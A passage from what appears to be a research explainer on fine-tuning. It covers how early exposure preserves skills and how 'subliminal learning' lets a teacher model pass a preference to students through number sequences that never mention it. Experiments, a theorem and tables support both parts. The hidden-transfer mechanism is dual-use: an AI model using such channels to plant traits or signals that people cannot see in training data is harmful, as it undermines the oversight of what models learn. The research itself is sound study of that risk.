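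Early exposure lets the model develop specialised features for the target task. Suppose such a feature has a strength of 20 in the target data, and the model learns only features with an effective strength above 0.5 during pre-training. If the target data make up 5% of the pre-training mixture, the feature's effective strength is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the model learns it. If the later task never activates the feature, fine-tuning does not change it, just as training a linear model does not change its weights outside the subspace spanned by its training data.

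Large language models rarely have features that are exactly zero or tasks that overlap so neatly. The language-model experiments also measure loss, so they support the prediction about forgetting more directly than the explanation based on features. But early exposure improved retention in four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction-following data, at the same level of performance on the new task, and the larger model showed a similar improvement.

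Mixing 1% general text into the second stage also improved retention in the smaller model, as did using dropout (randomly switching off units) during that stage. Both added to the benefit of early exposure, though mixing in general text had a weaker effect on the target skill in the larger model. The retained loss doesn't show whether a model has lost its representations or only stopped using them, and these experiments don't measure relearning speed or OOD generalisation.

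### A trait passed on through numbers

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on inputs that seem unrelated to its data. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs that don't appear to express it. Cloud and colleagues, whose work is described in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), found that a teacher passed on a preference for an animal through data that didn't explicitly refer to it. They didn't find such transfer between independently initialised models, and they also proved a theorem about teachers and students that share an initialisation.

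The linear approximation near a network's starting point gives the outline. Suppose the teacher and student both start at θ₀, and fine-tuning moves the teacher by a small amount δ. The teacher's output on an input x then differs from the student's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

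Δ = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ·Δ = η Σ ‖J(x)δ‖²

This can't be negative because it is a sum of squares, so imitating the teacher on any inputs can't move the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. If the teacher made that change by taking a small gradient step towards a trait, then to first order the student's step can't increase the trait loss.

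In a two-weight linear model, suppose the teacher starts with weights (0, 0) and learns to output 5 on the input (1, 2), which represents the trait. Its weights become (1, 2), so it outputs 3 on the unrelated input (1, 1). A student that also starts at (0, 0) and learns to copy this output ends at (1.5, 1.5), which raises its output on the trait input from 0 to 4.5. If the student starts at (4, 0) instead, it ends at (3.5, −0.5), and its output on the trait input falls from 4 to 2.5. Only a student that starts with the same weights as the teacher is guaranteed not to move away from the teacher's trait.

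Tang and colleagues tested whether a teacher language model can pass a preference to a student only if the two share an initialisation. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, then trained students on number sequences the teachers generated. Control students learned from numbers generated by a model that had not been fine-tuned. They then measured how likely each student was to name that animal when asked for a preference.

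The experiments used two model families, Pythia and OLMo. The table shows the share of student runs in which the preference was stronger than in every control, and the median increase among those runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
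| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more runs exceeded the controls than chance would produce. Transfer also occurred between OLMo models pre-trained on different collections of text. So none of the properties tested (initial weights, data order, pre-training data, size and architecture) is one that the teacher and student have to share for transfer to occur. But transfer was usually small when they were different models. The medians also exclude runs that did not exceed the controls.

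The theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient to rule out movement in the opposite direction. These results are consistent with that, and they show that transfer can also occur without a shared starting point. Only the "same model" comparisons meet the theorem's condition, because fine-tuning in this experiment begins at the end of pre-training, and by then two networks with the same initial random weights but a different data order have different parameters.

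Sharing random weights still seemed to matter in Pythia, where it raised the success rate from 19% to 47% when the data order differed. In OLMo, the rate was 37% with or without shared random weights when the pre-training data differed. The theorem doesn't predict the size of these effects, because it concerns one small step and guarantees only that the overlap isn't negative.

Part of the signal may be simple enough for different models to use. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched its answers only in how often each number came first. In Pythia, students that were the same model as the teacher still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. In OLMo, they acquired only 5% to 36%, so more of the signal was probably in the order or context of the numbers.

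Transfer also occurred when students generated their own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token. These probabilities can reflect the teacher's preference by being higher for animal names, even if the text never mentions an animal. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, with animal names removed. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student were the same model, though other tokens related to the animal may have carried it.
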